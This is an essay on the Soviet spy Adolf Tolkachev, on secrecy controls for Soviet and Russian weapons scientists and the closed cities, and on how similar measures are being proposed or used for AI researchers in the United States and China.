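In January 1977 Adolf Tolkachev approached a driver at a Moscow petrol station used by diplomats, asked in English whether he was American, and left a folded note on the car seat. By chance, the driver was the head of the CIA's Moscow station. The KGB often sent false volunteers, known as dangles, to identify CIA officers and have them expelled, so CIA headquarters ordered the station chief not to reply.

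The man tried twice more in February and again in May, when he banged on the car. In December he gave an American at a market two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters found them interesting but thought they would do the Soviet Union too little damage to rule out a trap. In February 1978, the Pentagon happened to ask the CIA for exactly this kind of information.

The volunteer was afraid to put his name on paper, but by now he understood that the CIA was afraid to meet a man it couldn't identify. He therefore wrote down all but two digits of his telephone number and stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood, each showing one of the missing digits, while the station chief's wife drove past. On 1 March he handed over 11 more pages, which included his name, address and place of work.

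The CIA first had him post three letters with secret writing on the back. Someone, presumably a Soviet censor, opened all three and missed the writing. A CIA officer met him on New Year's Day 1979, when many potential watchers were celebrating, and collected 91 pages of notes. On his website, Hoffman counts 21 meetings over six years, none of which the KGB detected.

### Why he volunteered

Tolkachev's wife, Natalia, was an antenna specialist at the same institute. The authorities had executed her mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp. He returned in 1955 and died soon afterwards. Tolkachev told his case officers that her parents' treatment was a key reason for his spying. Hoffman said in an interview for NPR's *From Blueprints To Betrayal* (2015) that Tolkachev "inherited her rage".

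The clearance checks covered contact with convicted relatives, but Natalia's parents were long dead, and officials could not easily detect a grudge by searching records.

Tolkachev also called himself "a dissident at heart". He wrote in April 1979 that Sakharov and the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had influenced him, though the only Solzhenitsyn he had read was what a Soviet magazine had published. He started writing leaflets, then decided they were useless. He thought it would be senseless for someone with his clearance to approach dissidents who knew foreign journalists, because at the slightest suspicion the authorities would isolate or kill him. Because of the controls, open dissent looked about as dangerous to him as espionage, which would do the Soviet state more harm.

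Money was also a motive. The institute paid Tolkachev 250 roubles a month plus a 40 per cent secrecy bonus, nearly three times the average Soviet wage. He first wanted the CIA to pay him as much as Viktor Belenko had received for flying a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976. Tolkachev said he had learned the amount from security officers who briefed the institute's scientists. At one point he asked for a sum with "six zeroes", but he settled for an annual salary equal to the US president's, with increases in later years. The CIA kept most of the money for him in the United States.

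Tolkachev said he wanted the money mainly as proof that the CIA valued his work. He suggested giving some of it to the families of persecuted dissidents, but the CIA apparently found no safe way to do so. But he also bought a car, apparently acquired a country house, and argued that the CIA should convert his interest at the black-market rate. His many small requests were mostly for medicine, books, razor blades, and rock music and drawing pens for his son. His grievance probably drove him to keep approaching Americans for more than a year without a reply, and the money probably made him feel appreciated once they answered.

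### What the institute let him read

Tolkachev had worked since 1954 at NIIR, an institute that designed radars for fighter aircraft and was later renamed Phazotron. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015), a review of Hoffman's book, names a different radar institute, NIIP. Tolkachev described himself as a leading systems designer. He shared an open office with 24 other people, so he could hardly photograph secret papers there unnoticed.

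Most of what Tolkachev photographed had little to do with his own job. Royden calls the office that issued documents the library, though in a Soviet institute the First Department normally did this work. Tolkachev could sign out papers from other projects in his institute. He needed written permission from another institute to borrow its papers, and he evidently got it. The office recorded each loan on a card under his name.

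In June 1980 Tolkachev warned the CIA that if the KGB suspected a leak, the cards listing the documents he had borrowed would quickly make him the leading suspect. CIA technicians forged a card with a much shorter list, and in March 1981 he replaced the real one with it. The staff who issued the documents do not seem to have noticed the swap or asked why one engineer needed so many papers. He was a trusted employee of 25 years who had the right clearance and returned what he borrowed.

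Getting papers out of the building was harder, because the rules kept changing:

| Period | Rule at the institute | How Tolkachev copied documents | What he delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 1979 | Staff could borrow any number of documents for the day | Took them home at lunch and used a 35 mm camera clamped to a chair | More than 150 rolls of film in October and December 1979 |
| December 1979 to February 1980 | Borrowers had to leave their building pass at the library | Used miniature CIA cameras in the men's toilet | Four full cameras, about 400 frames |
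| From February 1980 | The institute dropped the rule | Went home at lunch again | Almost 200 rolls in June 1980 |
| By November 1981 | The institute restored the rule | Got his pass back by saying that his boss was reading the documents | Several rolls in December 1981 and over a dozen in February 1982 |
| By December 1982 | Nearly everyone handed in their pass on leaving, and needed written permission to go out except at lunch | Still used his 35 mm camera, probably at home | Over a dozen rolls at each of two meetings in spring 1983 |
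| After April 1983 | Security staff had investigated a possible leak | Used miniature cameras and wrote notes | 186 frames and 61 pages of notes in 1984 |

The institute dropped the pass rule in 1980 because it was impractical for the staff. Most of them were women, who needed to shop during the lunch hour, but the library closed then, so they could not return their documents and collect their passes.

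If the 35 mm rolls had the usual 36 exposures, the June 1980 delivery contained about 7,000 frames, and a dozen rolls in 1983 contained just over 400. The later rules therefore greatly reduced how much Tolkachev could photograph. But a few pages can describe a new radar, and no check at the door could stop him from writing down at home what he had read during the day.

During an investigation in April 1983, security staff urgently asked for a list of everyone with access to information on a fighter's target-recognition system. Tolkachev had passed that information to the CIA the month before. He took the next day off, drove to the country and burned his instructions, books and money. For several days, he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in.

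Nothing came of the investigation. Nobody has explained what prompted it, since the CIA did not send Tolkachev's report on the system to other agencies until June. The security staff were asking a sensible question, but they apparently did not check who had been borrowing papers outside their own field. The CIA then forbade Tolkachev to take documents home and refused his repeated requests to replace his large camera. The CIA's caution, as well as the institute's rules, kept his output low in 1984.

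The operation would have been far harder in a fenced city. Tolkachev lived about 400 metres from the American embassy, so he had an excuse to walk near it every day. His institute could control access to its building and papers, but after work he went home to a city with many foreigners.

### How the CIA lost him

In early 1983 the CIA told Edward Lee Howard, a new officer, about Tolkachev because it planned to post Howard to Moscow that summer. Howard then failed a security review that included several lie-detector tests, and the CIA dismissed him in April. He took the dismissal badly, drinking heavily and making harassing phone calls to the Moscow station.

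Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in August 1985, told the Americans that a former CIA officer had met the KGB in Austria in September 1984. That former officer, Howard, reportedly met the KGB again in Vienna in April 1985. Royden has "little doubt" that Howard betrayed Tolkachev, but does not know at which meeting. Aldrich Ames, a serving CIA officer who began spying for the KGB that spring, also gave it Tolkachev's name. The institute's controls had failed to identify Tolkachev in six years, and the KGB learned of him from disloyal Americans.

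The sign-out cards were useful once the KGB had a suspect. In *The Downfall of Agent Sphere* (2015), Vladimir Zaitsev, the KGB officer who led the arrest, quotes another security veteran's account of the search. It says investigators went through the cards and found that Tolkachev had shown an unusual interest in stealth aircraft "beginning in 1981". Tolkachev swapped his card that year, so the date may only be when the surviving record began.

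KGB officers stopped Tolkachev's car on a quiet road outside Moscow. His wife seems to have been driving. The officers pulled him out, handcuffed him and took off his clothes, under orders not to let him kill himself. The CIA's *A Look Back* (2008) dates the arrest to 9 June 1985. On 13 June the CIA saw his usual signal for a meeting, an open window in his flat. More than a dozen KGB men were waiting in the bushes when his case officer arrived.

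The CIA had offered to smuggle the family out through Finland, but Tolkachev refused to consider it because his wife and son did not want to leave. The Soviet Union executed him on 24 September 1986. Royden, writing in 2003, found no sign that the authorities had punished Tolkachev's family, but according to later accounts his wife went to prison for three years.

### The two billion dollars

Tolkachev's documents covered radars for several of the newest Soviet fighters, including the MiG-29, MiG-31 and Su-27, as well as air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles. Satellites and listening stations could detect many of these weapons once the Soviet Union tested or deployed them. Tolkachev supplied test results and specifications years earlier, some for weapons still under development.

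The United States planned to send bombers and cruise missiles in at low altitude, so it needed to know whether Soviet fighters could find and hit aircraft flying below them, where echoes from the ground confuse a simple radar. Hoffman says in The Journal's *The story of the most important Cold War spy* that American analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had radars that could do this, and that Tolkachev settled the matter within a few years.

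The phrase "billion dollar spy" comes from a 1980 US Air Force estimate. According to Murphy, the Air Force calculated that Tolkachev's material had saved $2 billion in research and development. David Rolph, one of Tolkachev's case officers, gives a similar figure in Spyscape's *The Billion-Dollar Spy* and attributes it to the US military.

The estimate came from the Air Force, which used the material, and that makes it better than a figure from the CIA officers who ran him. But it depends on what the Air Force would otherwise have spent developing equipment for the wrong threat, which nobody can observe. It also dates from the second year of meetings, so it does not cover the whole case. The published accounts do not explain how the Air Force calculated it.

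The evidence that the material changed decisions is firmer. In December 1979 the Defense Department told the CIA that the Air Force had completely reversed its plans for an electronics package on one of its latest fighters. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, points out that the $70 million often mentioned in connection with this package was its projected cost, not a saving. A Defense Department task force kept working through Tolkachev's papers until about 1990.

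Zaitsev gives a much higher figure of $20 billion, which he suggests multiplying by five for inflation. The security veteran he quotes claims that the KGB fed false data through Tolkachev for ten months and so ruined the American stealth bomber. This could not have happened after the arrest, because the KGB seized Tolkachev's case officer four days later and ended the contact. The KGB might have planted false papers at the institute before the arrest, but Tolkachev's last two deliveries gave the CIA only 90 readable frames and 38 pages of notes.

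Combat results cannot show how much Tolkachev contributed to the poor record of Soviet-built fighters against American ones since the Cold War, though some admirers also credit him with it. Hoffman himself mentions poor Soviet training and pilots who had to follow orders from the ground, and he rejects the "extravagant claim" that Tolkachev ended the arms race.

### Was Tolkachev a KGB invention?

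In a 2008 article, *The Spy Who Came in for the Gold*, Fischer argues that the KGB controlled Tolkachev from the start. He finds it implausible that a man could approach CIA officials in Moscow six or seven times without the KGB noticing, and then obtain papers outside his own field from a guarded institute. He also calculated that the journey home by public transport took about an hour, too long for Tolkachev to photograph documents there at lunch.

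In a letter to *The Washington Times*, Fischer (2015) called Tolkachev "a figment of the KGB's creation and the CIA's imagination". He drew on a memoir by Rem Krasilnikov, a KGB general who ran false agents. Krasilnikov compared the CIA's search for whoever betrayed Tolkachev to looking for a black cat in a dark room when there is no cat.

There were good precedents for suspicion. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* summarises Fischer's research on nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. Like Tolkachev, a supposed CIA agent code-named EASTBOUND sold information on Soviet radars. Fischer, quoted in Chris Intel Corner's *Well that was fast…* (2016), says Soviet and East German sources have confirmed that EASTBOUND was a double agent. Fischer calls him and Tolkachev "fraternal twins".

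The resemblance shows that the KGB was willing to use radar secrets as bait, but not that it did so with Tolkachev. Some of Fischer's other evidence is weak. He treats the name Adolf as a KGB joke and repeats a Soviet newspaper's story that Tolkachev's first request was for Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. In Royden's account, Tolkachev didn't ask for the book until April 1983, along with a Bible and the memoirs of Israeli prime minister Golda Meir.

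Hoffman, who knew Moscow from his time as a newspaper's bureau chief there, argues in *The billion dollar spy* (2015) that Tolkachev could easily have gone home and back in a lunch break. Hoffman later defended Tolkachev's technical information as genuine. Fischer replied that the CIA had never released it. This is a fair objection, because outside experts cannot judge the quality of information they haven't seen.

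The best evidence against Fischer comes from the Soviet leadership. On 25 September 1986, the day after the execution, the Politburo discussed people imprisoned for political crimes. In the working record, translated as *Session of Politburo of CC CPSU*, the KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, reported that Tolkachev's sentence had been carried out. Mikhail Gorbachev said that American intelligence had paid Tolkachev generously and that he "was caught with 2 million rubles". Chebrikov added that Tolkachev had given the enemy very important military-technical secrets. The Bukovsky Archive's *Political Prisoners & State criminals* (2016) has a separate translation of the same exchange.

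Gorbachev probably had the amount wrong. Tolkachev had burned his roubles in 1983, and the later payments Royden records come to little more than 200,000. Zaitsev writes of two million dollars in American banks, so Gorbachev may have confused those deposits with cash.

Fischer has suggested that someone might have falsified the record. The National Security Archive (2016) traces it to about 10,000 pages of exhibits from the 1992 trial of the Soviet Communist Party. An English translation of the passage appeared in 1994, fourteen years before Fischer published his theory, so nobody forged it to answer him. Chebrikov could have lied to the Politburo, but he had no obvious reason to pretend, in a secret meeting, that a successful KGB operation had been a serious loss.

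Tolkachev was almost certainly genuine. The record is better evidence of this than the praise from the CIA or the boasts of retired KGB officers, who all had reputations to protect. The quantity of material also makes a hoax unlikely, since his deliveries in late 1979 and June 1980 alone held more than 12,000 frames of film, if the rolls were of the usual length. American analysts found that his early reports agreed with their satellite photographs and intercepted signals. The KGB gave away true information to make false agents believable, but it would have needed an extraordinary reason to reveal this much about weapons that were not yet in service.

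## The closed cities and secret institutes after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons specialists lost most of the benefits that had made their isolation worth accepting. Soviet officials had used high pay, well-stocked shops, secrecy pledges, travel bans and fences together, so it is hard to tell from the Soviet period which kept people in place. In the 1990s the good pay and supplies disappeared, but the fences and some of the travel bans remained. Western governments feared that unpaid bomb designers would sell their knowledge to hostile states, but very few are known to have tried.

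### The 1992 law

The law of 14 July 1992 made the closed cities, until then an official secret, a category of local government. Nudnenko (2025), in *Особенности правового статуса личности* ("Features of the Legal Status of the Individual"), describes the law as it now stands. The president can create a closed city or move its boundaries without consulting the residents, whose views would count elsewhere in Russia. Outsiders need consent from the city authorities, the federal agency in charge of the city and the FSB to buy a flat, unless they have a permanent contract with the enterprise the city was built for. The limits on entry and residence also restrict who can do business there.

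Some of the old layout survives too. In Seversk, rules from 2013 divide the territory into a zone for the plant, where sentries check passes, and a second controlled zone for the town.

In Stalin's time the police sent departing builders to Magadan. Now people who stop working in a closed city and want to leave can get federal money to buy a home elsewhere. The city also pays their rail fares and the cost of transporting up to five tonnes of belongings.

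### Months without pay

By 1999 the Russian government was spending less than 15 per cent of what it had spent on nuclear weapons work in 1990. Many plants cut wages instead of dismissing people, and paid the wages months late. Nuclear workers went on strike repeatedly in the mid-1990s, according to Sokova.

The crisis became national news when Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, apparently took his own life in his office on 30 October 1996. His deputy said the staff had not been paid since May and nobody had answered the laboratory's letters to President Boris Yeltsin and the prime minister (Reeves, 1996, *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*). Nechai had told the director of Los Alamos that he was using bank loans to pay wages.

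Later writers have treated the unpaid wages as the cause of Nechai's suicide. The sociologist Theodore Gerber wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that Nechai could no longer bear being unable to help employees who were "close to starvation". A physicist at the laboratory was more careful, calling Nechai's pain at facing unpaid workers "possibly the main reason", according to Physics Today's *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*.

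Most of the staff at both weapons laboratories stayed. Physics Today reported in January 1997 that the workforce was at about 75 per cent of its 1980s level, although weapons design was by then less than a fifth of the work. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that the number of researchers in Russian science as a whole had fallen by about half by 1999.

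The dates do not quite match, and scientists in Moscow could find business jobs that hardly existed in a forest town. Still, the comparison suggests that privileges were not the only thing keeping the designers there. They had heavily subsidised flats and heating, many grew much of their own food, and a family that left would have had to find and pay for a home elsewhere.

### Stopped on the way to North Korea

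The best-documented attempt to leave for a hostile state involved missile engineers from Miass, a city in the Urals. Most worked for the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the short-range Scud. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* reconstructs the attempt from press reports.

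In February 1992, a recruiter named Anatoly Rubtsov began offering specialists in Miass $1,500 to $4,000 a month to work abroad. He posed as a Russian official but was working for North Korea. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* quotes a Russian security official as saying that the organisation in Miass was in "quite a tough financial position" and that the offer attracted interest. Ten of the recruits went to North Korea in August to check that the jobs were real.

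On 15 October police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. They stopped a second group on 5 November, which brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group in a rest house near Moscow for two months, then sent them home. Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend relations, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

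A Washington Post report carried by IOL dates the arrests to the summer of 1993, but this must be wrong, because the Russian news agency Itar-Tass had already reported the engineers' return to Miass that February.

Workplace security rules had failed, since Rubtsov had approached managers openly and ten men had already made the trip. Airport police stopped the rest. Missile designers had also lived under looser controls than nuclear designers, in or near open cities, but one case is not enough to establish that this was why the rules failed.

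The evidence that nuclear physicists headed for North Korea is much weaker. The chronology lists 36 physicists whom officials supposedly stopped at Khabarovsk airport in 1992, but it notes that the airport reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The introduction to *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) says that the attempt at Miass was the only one known to involve a large group, and that no concrete evidence of other departures had emerged.

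Some weapons scientists could have left quietly, or stayed at home and sent information abroad by fax or computer. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* disagreed about whether Russian help to North Korea's missile programme had ended in the early 1990s. Alexander Pikayev, a defence analyst quoted in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), agreed that many scientists had left the closed cities, but said they went to the West.

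### What specialists said they would do

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist, surveyed specialists for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He covered five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and three missile enterprises, in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev. In the nuclear cities, 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month. Rubtsov's lowest offer in 1992 had been thirty times that. Tikhonov also found these differences:

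| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Living or economic conditions had declined since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |

The nuclear specialists were worse off by these measures but less interested in leaving, so hardship alone does not explain who wanted to go. The closed cities may have selected for people who were attached to them, or living there may have created that attachment. Residents may instead have been more careful about telling an interviewer that they wanted to live abroad.

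Twenty-one per cent of the missile specialists said they would work in another country's military industry. One respondent in the nuclear cities saw nothing wrong with going wherever the money was: "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Gerber asked more directly about work in hostile states. For their survey, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq.

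The US State Department paid for the survey to find out whether Western research grants made scientists less likely to work in hostile states. Of those who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider doing so, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a report of a lecture by Ball. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

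Ball concluded that "the programs work". The survey supports this less firmly than she put it, because the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects at home and less reason to leave. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones, which suggests that skill at winning grants was not the whole explanation, although Western grants were often larger.

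Interviewers also told respondents that the survey would help to evaluate Western aid. Scientists who had received aid therefore had a reason to make it look successful, while those who hadn't might have hoped to get some by sounding dangerous.

The largest gap is in who took part, because the atomic ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The 602 respondents included no one interviewed at Sarov or Snezhinsk, and all 20 institutes surveyed were open ones whose staff had received some Western money. Ball and Gerber got into eleven closed biological institutes in 2004 and collected 600 more interviews, but only by agreeing to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers. Respondents probably knew the people questioning them, so Gerber and Ball left these answers out of their 2008 article, though they say the results were very similar.

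Both surveys recorded what people were willing to tell a stranger, and people who would consider a job may not take it. Still, the surveys show that a sizeable minority had no firm objection to working for such states. A lack of offers, border controls or the difficulty of moving must therefore help explain, along with loyalty, why so few are known to have left.

### What Western money paid for

The largest programme aimed at individual scientists was the International Science and Technology Center. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded it, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. Teams applying for its civilian research grants had to include some former weapons researchers. Projects included work on reactor safety, plutonium storage and pollution detectors. The centre paid scientists directly rather than through the ministry or the laboratory directors.

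By the start of 1997, the centre was paying 1,300 of the 5,000 scientists at Chelyabinsk-70. By December 2007 it had provided $785.2 million for 2,578 proposals involving 69,218 people. That is about $11,300 per person, or almost nineteen years' pay at $50 a month, though some of the money must have gone on equipment and other costs.

The US National Research Council reviewed the International Science and Technology Center in the 1990s and judged it "successful and effective" at reducing scientists' incentive to sell weapons knowledge. That judgment is plausible for the worst years, when a modest grant could replace a missing salary. But the centre's grants also helped Russia keep its weapons laboratories staffed until it could afford to pay for them again. Russia left the centre in 2015.

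The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the United States and Russia agreed to in September 1998, had the harder task of creating permanent civilian jobs in the closed cities, starting with Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk, so that Russia could shrink its weapons plants. It opened computing centres in Sarov and Snezhinsk and planned to make dialysis machines at a warhead plant in Sarov.

The programme never had enough money for this aim. Its American budget was $7.5 million in 2000 and $26.6 million in 2001. Sokova cites an estimate, based on the Russian ministry's information, that closing just two warhead plants and finding work for their 10,000 employees would cost about $100 million. In May 2001 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 70 per cent of the programme's spending had been in the United States, and criticised the choice of projects.

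The fence made the problem worse because businesses hesitated to invest in remote towns that their own staff needed permission to enter. A European development bank had made more than $100 million available for small businesses in the closed cities, but by April 2001 it had lent less than $1.5 million in the three pilot cities.

### Who pays for the cities now

All ten nuclear cities are still closed, as were 28 other settlements in 2019. Around 2000, President Vladimir Putin's government spoke favourably of opening the nuclear cities once the plants had better protection of their own. Its support had weakened even before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, according to Sokova (2008) in *The Closed Nuclear Cities*.

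The fences were not very effective by then. In February 2002, Greenpeace activists, a member of parliament and a television crew got into Zheleznogorsk through a hole in the wire and reached a store of spent nuclear fuel. The next month, police in the region around Lesnoy arrested three armed men, one of whom still had a valid pass to the city from years earlier, when his family lived there.

For a few years, the closed cities could keep the taxes they collected and offer tax breaks. Outside companies registered there to avoid paying tax elsewhere, and some local officials took bribes to let them in. Sokova dates this privilege to 1997 in one account and to a 1998 change in the law in another, while Kudrik (1998) traces it to the 1992 law itself. The 1998 date is too late, because Russian newspapers were already writing about abuses in October 1997.

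The federal government ended the tax breaks in 2001. It took back the value added tax, one of the cities' main sources of income, and returned part of it as subsidies, which made the cities dependent on Moscow again.

In the 1990s residents of the closed cities gained elected local authorities, and the plant director was no longer the only person with power. By 2001 the director in Zarechny was complaining that the city had left him out of discussions of its development plan. Residents used to elect the head of a closed city directly, but now the city council chooses from a shortlist drawn up by a commission, which includes representatives of the federal agency that runs the plant.

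### Treason cases

Russian scientists can now publish and travel much more freely than Soviet scientists could, but the FSB may later treat the contacts they make as treason. The best-known cases come from the Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, an open institute that studies flight at hypersonic speeds, more than five times the speed of sound. Anatoly Maslov, one of its leading researchers, received a 14-year prison sentence in May 2024, and its director, Alexander Shiplyuk, received 15 years that September. The FSB arrested a third colleague, Valery Zvegintsev, in 2023.

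That year their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information and found none. The courts heard the cases in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks missed something or the prosecutors were wrong.

Earlier defendants had also passed such checks. Svyatoslav Bobyshev and Yevgeny Afanasyev, specialists in gas dynamics at a technical university in St Petersburg, had lectured at a partner university in China at least six times. Their former rector said that the department chairman, the security department and an export control commission all examined such lectures. A court nevertheless sentenced the two men to 12 and 12½ years in 2012, and Afanasyev died in prison in 2015, according to *Russian Academia Divided Over FSB Vetting of Research Papers* (Litvinova, 2015).

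In 2015 the FSB arrested Vladimir Golubev, of the nuclear centre in Sarov, over a paper on explosives that followed a conference talk in Prague. He said all the information had already appeared in scientific journals, and he was freed under an amnesty within about three months. Prosecutions over international publication and cooperation were still regular in May 2026, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026).

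### Room 663

On 16 May 2025 Moscow State University issued an order requiring staff to get approval before making almost any work public. T-invariant's *Don't leave room 663* reports that the order covers articles, conference abstracts, seminar talks, remarks to the media and peer reviews. Staff must translate foreign-language texts into Russian, including tables and formulas, though the rules allow exceptions in the humanities. The university has about 10,000 teachers and researchers, who are supposed to submit their material through a single room in the university library for examination by a commission of 37 people.

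The order cites government guidelines from 2014. The university introduced similar rules in 2015, and some departments enforced them, but many staff ignored them. This time, some professors report threats to their bonuses. Others had not yet had to submit anything when they spoke to T-invariant, and one source thought the order had more to do with nervous administrators than with FSB pressure.

Scientists disagree about whether this goes beyond Soviet practice. Yuri Ryzhov, a member of the Academy of Sciences, said in 2015 that even Soviet First Departments "never vetted academic papers". Other scientists remember needing a certificate for every article to show that it contained no secrets, and Litvinova quotes a geographer as saying that nobody had ever repealed the requirement. Both accounts could be right if colleagues on an expert commission read the papers and the First Department only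 handled the certificates.

The security staff are more visible than the KGB's undercover deputy directors were. Moscow's Higher School of Economics, a civilian university, has appointed a vice-rector who, according to his published biography, ran a regional branch of the FSB.

The Soviet lists of secrets were themselves secret, so the rules were probably less clear and predictable than some of the scientists T-invariant interviewed thought. The commissions reading papers in 2015 also worked from documents that they could not show to the authors. But Soviet scientists with secret knowledge had little chance to speak abroad, while their successors can get permission, give the talk and face a treason charge years later.

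## What the Soviet precedent says about secluding AI researchers

Security specialists and forecasters have begun to describe restrictions on AI researchers that resemble those on Soviet weapons scientists. In China, some staff at private AI companies reportedly already need permission to travel abroad.

### Scenarios and security plans

The closest thing to a closed city for AI researchers appears in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. In it, China falls behind the United States because it has too few advanced chips. The Chinese government sends every new chip it can make or smuggle to one Centralized Development Zone, which comes to hold millions of processors and 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The government also gathers the country's AI researchers there under guard. The scenario is a best guess based on trends, war games and expert advice, and is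 not evidence of a real plan.

China's actual state-backed institutes have been easier to find. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes two groups in the same Wuhan development zone. One announced its plans in May 2021, and the other, from Beijing, set up an institute there in November 2022. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) writes that AI with the full range of human abilities has become a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised planning. But a government can plan research centrally without secluding the researchers.

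*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers an American version of the closed city. A US government commission had suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. The paper imagines this project as a desert compound to which the government would send chips and top researchers. It argues that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would sabotage or attack it rather than wait for the project to succeed.

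Other work concerns how AI companies could protect themselves. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security from level 1 to level 5, which should withstand the most important operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe what each level would require to protect the methods and know-how behind AI systems, without saying who should adopt it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have drafted rules for level 5 with help from security staff at AI companies. Both include controls that a Soviet First Department would have recognised:

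| Control | Version for AI companies | Source | Soviet version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Possibly homes on or beside the site | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Homes and plant inside one fence |
| Vetting | Questionnaire modelled on the US government's, with new checks every 13 to 18 months | Thiergart and colleagues | KGB searches of police and security records |
| Knowledge | Only one compartment each for staff with the most sensitive ideas | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Code words and limits on what each scientist learned |
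| Travel | Security review before risky trips, with possible refusal | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | KGB and Party review before any foreign trip |
| Publications | Review of papers, blogs and social media | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Censorship using a secret list of topics |
| Departure | Restrictions after leaving the job | Thiergart and colleagues | Long or lifelong secrecy pledges; refusal of emigration |

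The resemblance does not show that anyone copied the Soviet Union, since wartime Los Alamos had similar rules. Level 5 would not necessarily gather everyone in one place, because the draft standard allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to distant data centres by encrypted links if the offices have shielded rooms like those intelligence agencies use.

Level 5 is still a plan. The group behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is building mock data centres with leading AI developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach the level sooner.

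### Travel limits in China

In March 2025, The Information reported that the hedge fund High-Flyer was holding the passports of key research staff at DeepSeek, the AI company it owns, so that they could not leave China without approval (summarised in NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*). According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees were affected, or whether the order came from managers or the government. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the United States.

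Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) then reported in May that the government required people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, and planned to add more people over time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) noted that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it covered every family. These details all came from unnamed sources.

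However, China has published related rules on leaving the country. Its cabinet, the State Council, announced them on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop citizens from leaving who have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Another article bans people who endanger national security through illegal acts abroad from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation.

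*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warned that officials could define these offences vaguely. But the rules apply to people accused of wrongdoing, so they do not confirm the reports that researchers who have broken no rule must ask permission to travel.

### Gathering and vetting the staff

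The security argument for housing researchers on site is that they would meet fewer outsiders and guards could watch and protect them more easily. Housing them would also be a smaller job than building Sarov, whose laboratory employed about 25,000 people by the early 1990s. The staff of a company the size of DeepSeek in early 2025 could fit in one apartment building.

Soviet planners also had a practical reason to gather people in one place, because reactors and explosives need workers nearby. But an AI researcher can run an experiment in a data centre in another region. If secure links work well enough, moving researchers to a closed site adds protection mainly against conversations, recruitment and surveillance outside work.

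Compartments inside the site would probably hinder research more than the fence around it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training method responds to different data. Strict compartments might keep the researcher from learning enough to choose the data well, but without controls, a colleague might paste the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Soviet scientists faced the same problem, and Khariton dealt with it by knowing the whole warhead design himself. AI research changes too quickly for one person to easily know all of it.

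A private company also cannot search government records as the KGB did. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say companies may need government help. ClearanceJobs, an American recruitment site for people with security clearances, says most AI talent is in the private sector.

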